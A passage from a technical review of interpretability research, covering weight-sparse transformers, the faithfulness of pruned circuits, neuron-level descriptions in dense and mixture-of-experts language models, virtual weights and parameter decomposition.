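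In one test, the models had to copy a letter from earlier in the text. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads before this treatment and 9 after. Across several tasks, the treatment left circuits with 5 to 97 times fewer connections. The heads' weight matrices stay dense, so the treatment makes it easier to see where information travels but not what determines where a head attends.

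Pruning a finished network is less promising. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular but did not simplify its computation. The paper compares circuits only when they reproduce the model equally accurately, because a circuit can look smaller just by being less accurate.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Most of these results depend on a search that keeps some parts of a network and disables the rest. Such a search could create a circuit instead of finding one, as with masks over random weights. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a weak test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node's values with those it takes on other, randomly chosen texts. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

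In February 2026, Drori published a replication on models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the gap was narrower. The circuits also looked interpretable.

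Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. The model had to predict "is" after a clause with a man's name and "when" after a clause with a woman's name. No model had learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real version of the task needed about 10 nodes.

Suppose, for example, that five nodes change the score of a word by 4, −3, 2, −2 and −1. The changes add up to zero, so the full network never favours the word. If a mask keeps only the first node, the word's score rises by 4. The pruned network then favours the word, even though the node and its weight both come from the full network.

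Even on the real tasks, some of the circuits worked differently from the models they came from. In one full model, an attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned version, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining values were close to zero everywhere except on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. After pruning, one distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question.

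The most informative test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the two people always had opposite genders. On these sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun from the first name, or it can use a shortcut and choose the opposite of the second person's pronoun. The shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the 77 resulting circuits used only the shortcut and were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

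### Is the fault in the pruning or in the sparse models?

Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method. The full models handled same-gender sentences well, and the tests don't show that their weights were harder to read than they seemed. Drori also distinguishes the method from the models, but the criticism still weakens the case for sparse training, because much of that case depends on the size of pruned circuits. The 16-fold difference might shrink or grow under a method that finds only faithful circuits.

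Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao's team replaced them with averages. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, but using them gave circuits of around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The nonsense task therefore doesn't refute the circuits in the OpenAI paper. The bracket circuit has the strongest support of these, because it correctly predicted how the full model would fail.

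One possible remedy is to stop the network from compensating for missing parts. Transformers rescale the residual vector before the final layer, so when pruning removes most of the signal, the rescaling amplifies what is left. Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, which made the circuits much larger. They did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this is not a complete fix.

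A stricter test disables many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen at random or to do as much damage as possible. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation should fail when some of those nodes are left on. The choice of subsets needs limits, because picking the most damaging subset for each sentence could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Researchers who split weights into simpler components have run into the same problem and switched to tests of this kind. Drori proposes first settling on a good measure of faithfulness, then changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then asking again whether sparse models have smaller circuits.

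Whether two models seem to share a circuit depends on similar choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 0% to 90% of their weights at zero to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared the circuits of a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance. The ten most important attention heads overlapped much more when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random.

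### Describing one weight at a time

Another way to test sparse training is to skip circuits and ask directly whether single weights have a meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for a random sample of non-zero MLP weights, over all the kinds of text a model was trained on. Their procedure runs automatically:

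1. Set one weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at each position in a body of text.
2. Show a language model the positions where the change is greatest, with up to eight tokens on either side.
3. Have it write 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters.
4. Test each function by turning the weight on only where the function is true, and then only where it is false.

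A good description should restore nearly all of the weight's effect in the first half of the last step and almost none in the second half. The score is the smaller of two numbers: the share of the effect restored where the function is true, and one minus the share restored where it is false. A random function that is true 40% of the time would score about 0.4. To pass, a function had to score at least 0.75 and be true at no more than half of all positions.

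One weight in the OpenAI model mattered when the current token was "import" or "from", and a function that checked for these two words restored all the weight's effect. The description then had to work on text the language model had not seen. The strictest test used ten separate samples of such text and required a reliably high average score.

| Model | Weights at zero | Passed on one new sample | Passed on ten new samples |
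|---|---|---|---|
| Code model from Gao and colleagues | about 99% | 35% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | about 98% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | none | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | none | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. According to the paper's abstract, 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but this range matches neither column. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These are the results for one new sample.

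The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design and were trained on the same stories. On the strict test, the sparse model had about six times as many describable weights as the other. This result doesn't depend on pruning, so Drori's criticism of circuits doesn't apply to it. The four models ranked in the same order when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other language models to write the descriptions, although the percentages changed by up to 30 percentage points.

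Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights failed the strict test. Many had so little effect that their scores were mainly noise. Among those with a large effect, about a quarter passed. In the dense models, hardly any single weight had a large effect, as one would expect if these models spread each function over many weights.

The test may also miss weights that have a clear meaning. The functions can check for particular tokens nearby but can't easily express something like "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When the functions could use tokens up to eight positions back, the score rose to 0.83.

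A description that passes the test also specifies when a weight matters, but not what it does. Sometimes that is still informative. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the descriptions of its nine non-zero input weights distinguish between numbers of one, two and three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron with 86 non-zero input weights seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its 20 most influential weights raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed", or on punctuation. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron would miss these exclusions.

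### Sparse neurons with dense weights

Neurons may be readable even without zero weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which only the eight most active could pass on a signal for any one token. Its weights were ordinary. A language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The score was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons.

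In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce a prediction almost fully, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The researchers found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so the circuits need the same scrutiny as Drori's. The scores for single neurons don't have this weakness.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a denser block to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each neuron in the imitation combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, and its weights reflected that combination. This is direct evidence that combining many specialised neurons into fewer can produce neurons that people find hard to read.

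Sparse activations may require only a modest increase in network size. In these small models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss the same required only about 2.3 times as many neurons. However, Gao and colleagues found that adding too much activation sparsity to sparse weights worsened the tradeoff between ability and circuit size. A readable neuron in Korznikov's model also has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, so knowing what activates it doesn't explain how the network computes its activation.

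### Sparse experts

Mixture-of-experts models also use sparse activations, and developers already have practical reasons to build them. In small artificial examples, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that expert models consistently represented features more separately than dense models did. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that in language models, using a smaller share of the experts makes each one easier to label. It describes experts with narrow jobs, such as keeping track of LaTeX, a typesetting language, but doesn't claim that each expert has only one job.

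An ordinary expert can still write to every residual channel, so the outputs of several experts are added together in the same channels. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 768 experts its own channel to write to and used 38 experts per token. The paper compared this design with a dense model and a standard expert model that needed about the same computation. A language model described each channel of the MLP output from example texts, and the readability score measured how much better the description fitted that channel than other channels.

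| Model | Loss | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| One channel per expert | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The standard expert model made the best predictions but had the least readable channels. Giving each expert its own channel made the channels about as readable as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, which scored 0.489. The new design had slightly lower loss than the dense model but stored more than twice as many weights. Mankash and colleagues also changed the model's prediction for the prompt "A rectangle has four" from "sides" to "degrees" by copying in the values of seven channels from a text about right angles.

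Gao and colleagues suggest using experts and sparse weights together. A network that doesn't use all its weights on every token might be able to have more non-zero weights without packing several computations into the same ones. The experts in Mankash's design have dense weights. Each takes input from all 768 channels and has 12,296 weights, so a reader may know what an expert's output represents but be unable to follow how the expert computes it.

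## Are the neurons of ordinary dense networks already readable?

Korznikov's and Mankash's teams designed their networks so that single units would have clear meanings. In 2026, several researchers argued that this may be unnecessary, because neurons in ordinary language models are much easier to read than most of the field had believed. If they are right, finding meaningful units does not require training a second model.

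### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret.

Neurons in language models looked even less readable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* later compared neurons in AlexNet, an image network, with principal components, the directions in which activations vary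 most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand.

In 2022, Zonglin Li and colleagues reported that only about 3% of the ReLU neurons in the language model T5-Base had a non-zero activation on an average input, and that the share was lower in larger models. But a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things, so this finding gave little reason to think that individual neurons could be interpreted on their own.

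### Small circuits made of neurons

Part of the case against neurons rested on an unfair comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work had compared autoencoder features with the outputs of MLP blocks instead of the activations of the neurons inside them. Those outputs are written in residual channels, and one active neuron changes nearly every channel, so preserving its effect this way requires keeping thousands of channels.

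Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with a test of grammar. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder examples put other nouns in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each neuron received a score:

(v − v′) × slope

Here v and v′ are the neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair. The slope measures how much the preference for the right verb changes when the activation changes slightly. Slopes are noisy in deep networks, so the researchers computed them in a simplified copy of the model. For instance, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The copy fixes that number at its value for the given sentence, so the function becomes multiplication by a constant. This scoring method, called RelP, takes one backward pass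 through the network, whereas the older method they compared it with used ten.

They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and kept only the highest-scoring ones. On 40 new pairs, they replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, and "nothing" means that every neuron has its average activation. Suppose the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing kept and 4.8 with only the circuit kept. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit's neurons with their averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the gap should drop to 1.

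Circuits of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons came very close to the ideal on both measures. With the older scoring method, circuits made of neurons were already about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, and RelP closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. The autoencoder circuits also had an advantage because they could include an "error" unit, which stands for everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Neurons need no such unit because they are parts of the model itself.

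In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. Anthropic's researchers had found a similar step using a cross-layer transcoder, which they had to train first.

Drori's criticism of pruned circuits applies only in part. Arora and colleagues picked neurons by a fixed score, which leaves less room to invent a circuit than a mask trained to make the circuit succeed. They also tested what happens without the circuit. But the new sentences followed the same templates as the old ones. The attention heads also kept working normally, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The result also doesn't show that each neuron has a clear meaning, since 200 polysemantic neurons could make an equally small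 circuit.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that neurons seem to mix concepts because each starts with one function and gradually adds related ones. The October 2026 essay calls this recursive generalization. Superposition, by contrast, implies that a network with too few neurons puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely interfere. Many such arrangements would work about equally well, so knowing that two concepts share a neuron would tell us almost nothing.

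One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. The connection is clear from the neuron's history, or from the "diy" case alone. Without either, someone might conclude that the neuron combined a spelling pattern with an unrelated phrase. The cat-and-car neuron may be similar. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

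Such a story is easy to make up afterwards, since almost any two things have something in common. But the two explanations make different predictions about size. If superposition causes the mixing, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser concepts instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

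Cammarata had modified these networks with architectural improvements that other engineers developed to help deep layers learn, but kept the model size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons then became easy to interpret. The original design still produces late layers that are hard to read, but Cammarata followed the least readable neurons through training and found that they had spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. If this is right, the late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to read because of a flaw in the design, not because of their size or density.

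In the human study by Zimmermann and colleagues, raters did slightly worse on the newest image networks than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). This result fits poorly with the idea that better architectures give more readable neurons. It doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's claim, because the study sampled units at random and compared designs that differed in many ways. But the study's raters came from outside the project, whereas Cammarata's claim depends on what counts as "easily interpretable".

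Cammarata also withdraws an earlier piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons, which they interpreted as storing the feature for later layers to recover. To recover it, a later neuron would have to combine the dog neurons in proportions that make "car" add up and "dog" cancel out. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require.

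In Gurnee and colleagues' study of compound terms, three ambiguous neurons together were enough to identify "social security", but that doesn't show that any later neuron adds up their outputs.

### Nine neurons in ten?

The essay's most quoted estimate concerns neuron "poles". Most current language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

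The first factor works like a gate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. If the gate receives 3 and the other input is −2, the activation is 2.86 × −2, or about −5.7. If the gate receives −3 instead, the activation is only about 0.28. A gated neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the texts that produce one sign, or pole, may be unrelated to those that produce the other. A reader who treats both poles as one thing will find many neurons more confusing than they are.

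From preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, apart from minor offshoots. About 7% do two related things, and researchers don't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. Models with and without experts gave roughly similar results, as did models of up to trillions of weights. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so 2% to 4% of its poles would still be 66,000 to 131,000.

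The estimate depends on several judgments about where to set cutoffs, which Cammarata discusses at length. A neuron's weaker activations include more loosely related material. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to people around Trump and to MAGA hats. Another responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether such a neuron has one function or three is partly a matter of taste. Tools can also make a neuron's functions seem unrelated when they aren't. The *Titanic* neuron appeared to have unrelated functions until a closer look showed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had analyzed only the text before each activation, so it missed the word that came next.

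The gap between 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 doesn't measure how much neurons have improved, because the models and tools differ and the newer count includes neurons with offshoots, which might have been classed as polysemantic in an older count. To find out how much of the change is real, someone would have to apply one fixed standard to old and new models.

### Testing written descriptions

A description of a neuron is more convincing if someone can use it to predict what the neuron will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors.

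They first tested how many active neurons matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%, a small but real amount of damage. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, it would increase perplexity by about 6%. They also report that neurons have most of their effect in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range.

This kind of sparsity is different from pruning. Different neurons may be active on each token, so nobody could delete 92.2% of the neurons from the file. But a reader who wants to explain one prediction can start with a much shorter list of neurons.

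Tigges and colleagues then examined how many different jobs each neuron has. Each time a neuron was strongly active, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later ones used its output, rather than relying only on whether the activating texts looked alike. They grouped these small circuits into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron takes part in the same computation on both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were genuinely polysemantic. One, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second one for tornadoes.

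AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them in ordinary language. A second model, which had only the description, faced several tests:

- It had to tell passages in which the neuron was active from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- It had to estimate the neuron's activation token by token on passages where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers put these estimates into the network in place of the real activations. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, counted as a share of the most that could be undone.
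- It had to write new text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. A description that says only "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from random text, but not from passages about Utah. The second is harder because a description has to get the strength right as well as the topic. If switching a neuron off raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible estimates could undo 0.008 of that increase, the written description would undo about 0.006. The third is the best evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the texts the agents based them on. Gao and colleagues similarly used their bracket circuit to predict new mistakes.

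All three tests favour strong activations. The paper finds that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken, so the many weak activations remain largely undescribed. The network can do without most of these weak activations on average text, but an average can hide large errors on unusual inputs, as Friedman and colleagues found with simplified models.

### What a neuron adds

Researchers have mostly tried to understand neurons through the texts that activate them. In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied a neuron's output vector, the column of weights that it adds to the residual stream, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

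One neuron in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. By the older standard, the neuron clearly appears to have two unrelated functions. An automated description based on the activating texts doesn't mention the name.

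To interpret such vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens (Jacobian lens), which estimates how a small change in the middle of a network would affect the final scores, averaged over many positions in many texts. This gives one matrix per layer, which turns a neuron's output vector into a list of words. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure depends on the lens being accurate. Anthropic had already described a refined version of the lens in October 2026, because some positions produce very noisy slopes that spoil the average.

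Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to compare neurons in different blocks, because their outputs don't need a separate interpretation for every layer.

Facts were harder to locate. Changing a single neuron usually doesn't make a model get a fact wrong, because many neurons contribute to it. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

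A network can spread facts over many neurons even if each neuron has one clear meaning. A hundred such neurons form 161,700 different groups of three, which a network could use to tell far more than 100 facts apart. The "living female footballer" feature would work this way. Someone checking what a model has stored about one footballer would still have to consider the whole group, because none of the three neurons is about that person.

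Descriptions of neurons are already good enough for some practical work that doesn't require reading the weights between neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen from their descriptions, activating texts and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

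### More neurons per token in larger models

The result that most activations are dispensable comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested how widely that result holds, using 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, six of them with experts. For each model, the group found the smallest share of neurons that must be kept on each token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%.

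In all four families of non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed went up in every family:

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
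| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron had a perfect ten-word description, size would still be an obstacle. At 250 words a minute, the descriptions for one token would take about nine hours to read in the smallest Gemma 3 model and eight days in the largest.

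Part of the increase may come from the test, which lets the loss rise by 2.9%. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller rise. The loss can rise by 0.087 nats in a model with a loss of 3 nats, but only by 0.058 in one with a loss of 2. Larger models also make finer predictions, which may need more neurons. The counts are much larger than the 200 neurons in Arora's circuits because these neurons have to preserve everything the model predicts at a token, while a grammar circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verbs.

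The group also found that the 92.2% figure excludes the shared expert, which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses on every token in addition to the experts that the router picks. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. If its neurons are counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still sparse, though less so than the original 7.8%.

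Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a neuron would respond to anything with brackets in it, but the router sends only computer code to that neuron's expert, the neuron will appear to be about code. In two models with experts, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard method that groups similar tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

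### How much has anyone understood?

Other researchers question the implications of this work. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. ARC's Jacob Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much.

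Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can state. Hilton's organisation, ARC, asks whether an explanation is complete enough to deduce how well a network performs. ARC could describe five of the 16 neurons in its network of 432 weights but still couldn't explain the network. Even a million good descriptions could leave a network unexplained in the same way.

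Potts's criticism was fairer in October than in November, when Tigges and colleagues published their tests and Shone and Dunlap reported similar conclusions from different methods. Cammarata accepts that some readers took the claims too far and that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% estimate independently.

Another objection, raised by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, concerns which documents Goodfire used. People want to understand networks partly to predict what they will do in untested situations, so the post suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, and on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should reveal more about what a model will do than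 reading the prompt would. The description "active in text about Colorado" may not meet this standard, since anyone can see that the text is about Colorado. The description of the "John" neuron does better because it specifies what the neuron will do to the output.

### Why readable neurons don't make the weights readable

Even if Cammarata is right and every neuron has a clear description, each stored MLP weight still connects a neuron to a residual channel, and the channels have no descriptions. A weight of 0.03 from channel 1,207 to a neuron for Colorado would still be obscure. A reader has to calculate virtual weights to relate one neuron to another.

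Llama 3.1 8B has about 204 billion virtual weights between its MLP neurons, or 25 times the number of weights in the file. It has 32 MLP blocks with 14,336 neurons each, which makes about 102 billion pairs of an earlier and a later neuron. Each pair has two virtual weights, one to the later neuron's gate and one to its other input. Reading all of them at one per second would take about 6,500 years. The count leaves out every connection that runs through attention.

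Many neurons in ordinary dense networks probably mean nothing. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Superposition is much more necessary in the stream, where 458,752 neurons write to 4,096 channels in Llama 3.1 8B, or 112 per channel. Linsefors also expects that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Another reason to doubt superposition in the neurons is that a method for splitting weights into parts found fewer active parts in MLP blocks than there are neurons.

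If Linsefors is right, the neurons are readable but the connections between them run through crowded channels. A large weight can then be interference even when both of its ends have a clear meaning, as was the case for the weight from "IN" to "utions" in Turner, Wu and Batson's tiny language model.

A rough calculation suggests how strong the interference could be. By inneratom-ai's figures, the 7-billion-weight OLMo needs about 105,000 neurons per token, and its stream has 4,096 channels. If all those neurons were equally active and wrote in random directions, the noise in a reading at the end of the stream would be about √(105,000/4,096), or five, times the full contribution of one neuron. Real output vectors aren't random and activations differ greatly in strength, so this isn't an estimate for the actual model. But it suggests that a neuron can rarely depend on a single earlier one.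 Groups of neurons have to write in the same direction, and a single virtual weight shows only a tiny part of their combined effect.

Gating also means that the sign of a virtual weight has no fixed meaning. Suppose an earlier neuron adds 1 to the input u · h of a later one. If the later neuron's gate receives 3, its activation rises by 2.86. If the gate receives −3, the activation falls by 0.14. A positive weight therefore excites the later neuron in some texts and slightly inhibits it in others, depending on what the rest of the network feeds into the gate. The standard for reading weights requires a rule that holds in every text, but this rule depends on the gate's input, which the weight doesn't show.

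When a neuron has several modes, the meaning of its weights also depends on which mode is active. The virtual weight from the "diy" neuron to a later neuron about home repairs would make sense for two of the "diy" neuron's three modes. But the same weight applies when the neuron responds to "iy" in some other word, where the connection may be a side effect that other neurons have to cancel.

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by explaining one behaviour at a time. A circuit of 200 neurons has at most about 40,000 virtual weights between them, which someone could read in 11 hours. Arora and colleagues calculate how strongly neurons are connected, but they freeze the gates, attention and normalisation at the values they take on a particular text. Like Anthropic's attribution graphs, the result describes only what the weights did on that text.

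## Do the weights become simple when split into other parts?

A circuit of 200 neurons can explain one behaviour on one kind of text, but the strengths of its connections change with the text. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights themselves into a sum of simple parts, chosen so that few parts matter on any one input.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of two parts:

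| | Part A | Part B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2, 1 |
| Second row | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 2 |

Part A responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and part B only to their difference. On the input (3, 3), part B outputs zero, so removing it doesn't change the result. On (3, −3), part A outputs zero and can be removed instead. Although none of the weights is zero, explaining either of these outputs requires only one part.

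For this matrix, the split is just another way to write the change of basis that made it diagonal. But a sum can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which is useful if features are in superposition. The matrix W of the pentagon model has two rows and five columns, so singular value decomposition gives at most two parts. Splitting W by feature gives five parts, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is present, the other four parts output zero.

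### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, but Goodfire argues that this description doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced the activations. The description may also reflect patterns in the text that the network never had to learn.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each matrix, then trained autoencoders on the activations of both versions. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

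A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in passages activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

One likely reason is that words are already sparse. "Giraffe", for example, is rare, and even a random network turns it into a recognisable pattern that an autoencoder can find. The features in random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts.

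Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find something real in trained models, though they don't rule it out. Other metrics, such as the sparsity of connections that Farnik and colleagues measured, can distinguish trained networks from randomly initialized ones.

### Three demands and a loss

A sum of parts can be accurate and still useless. The whole network counts as a single part that reproduces its outputs perfectly, and so does a list of its neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore asked for parts that add up to the original weights, of which as few as possible are needed on any input, and which are each as simple as possible. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

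mean(W − ΣP)² + β₁D(f(x), fₖ(x)) + β₂Σλᵖ

Each P is one part, and D measures the difference between two outputs. f(x) is the original network's output on the input x, and fₖ(x) is the output with only the k most important parts switched on. The last term raises each singular value λ of those k parts to a power p between 0 and 1 and adds up the results, which favours parts that use few directions. With p = ½, a single direction of strength 4 adds 2 to this term, while four directions of strength 1 add 4.

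APD chooses the k parts by estimating how much each part contributes to the output, based on the slope of the output with respect to the weights. It then runs the network with only those k parts, and training adjusts them until the output is close to the original.

Braun and colleagues tried this on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. In the pentagon model, APD found one part per feature. Each part pointed in almost exactly the right direction but was about 11% too short. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the parts were about 6% too short.

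Another network had to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), with 50 neurons. APD started with 130 parts, because some usually fall out of use during training, and found one part for each function. When the researchers removed half of the parts at random, the error hardly rose if they kept the parts for the functions in use, but rose a lot if they removed those as well. Some parts also helped slightly to compute a second function, and this was more common when the 50 neurons were split over two layers.

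This is the small network whose set-up mistakenly mixed other inputs into the target outputs, which makes it a weaker test than it seems.

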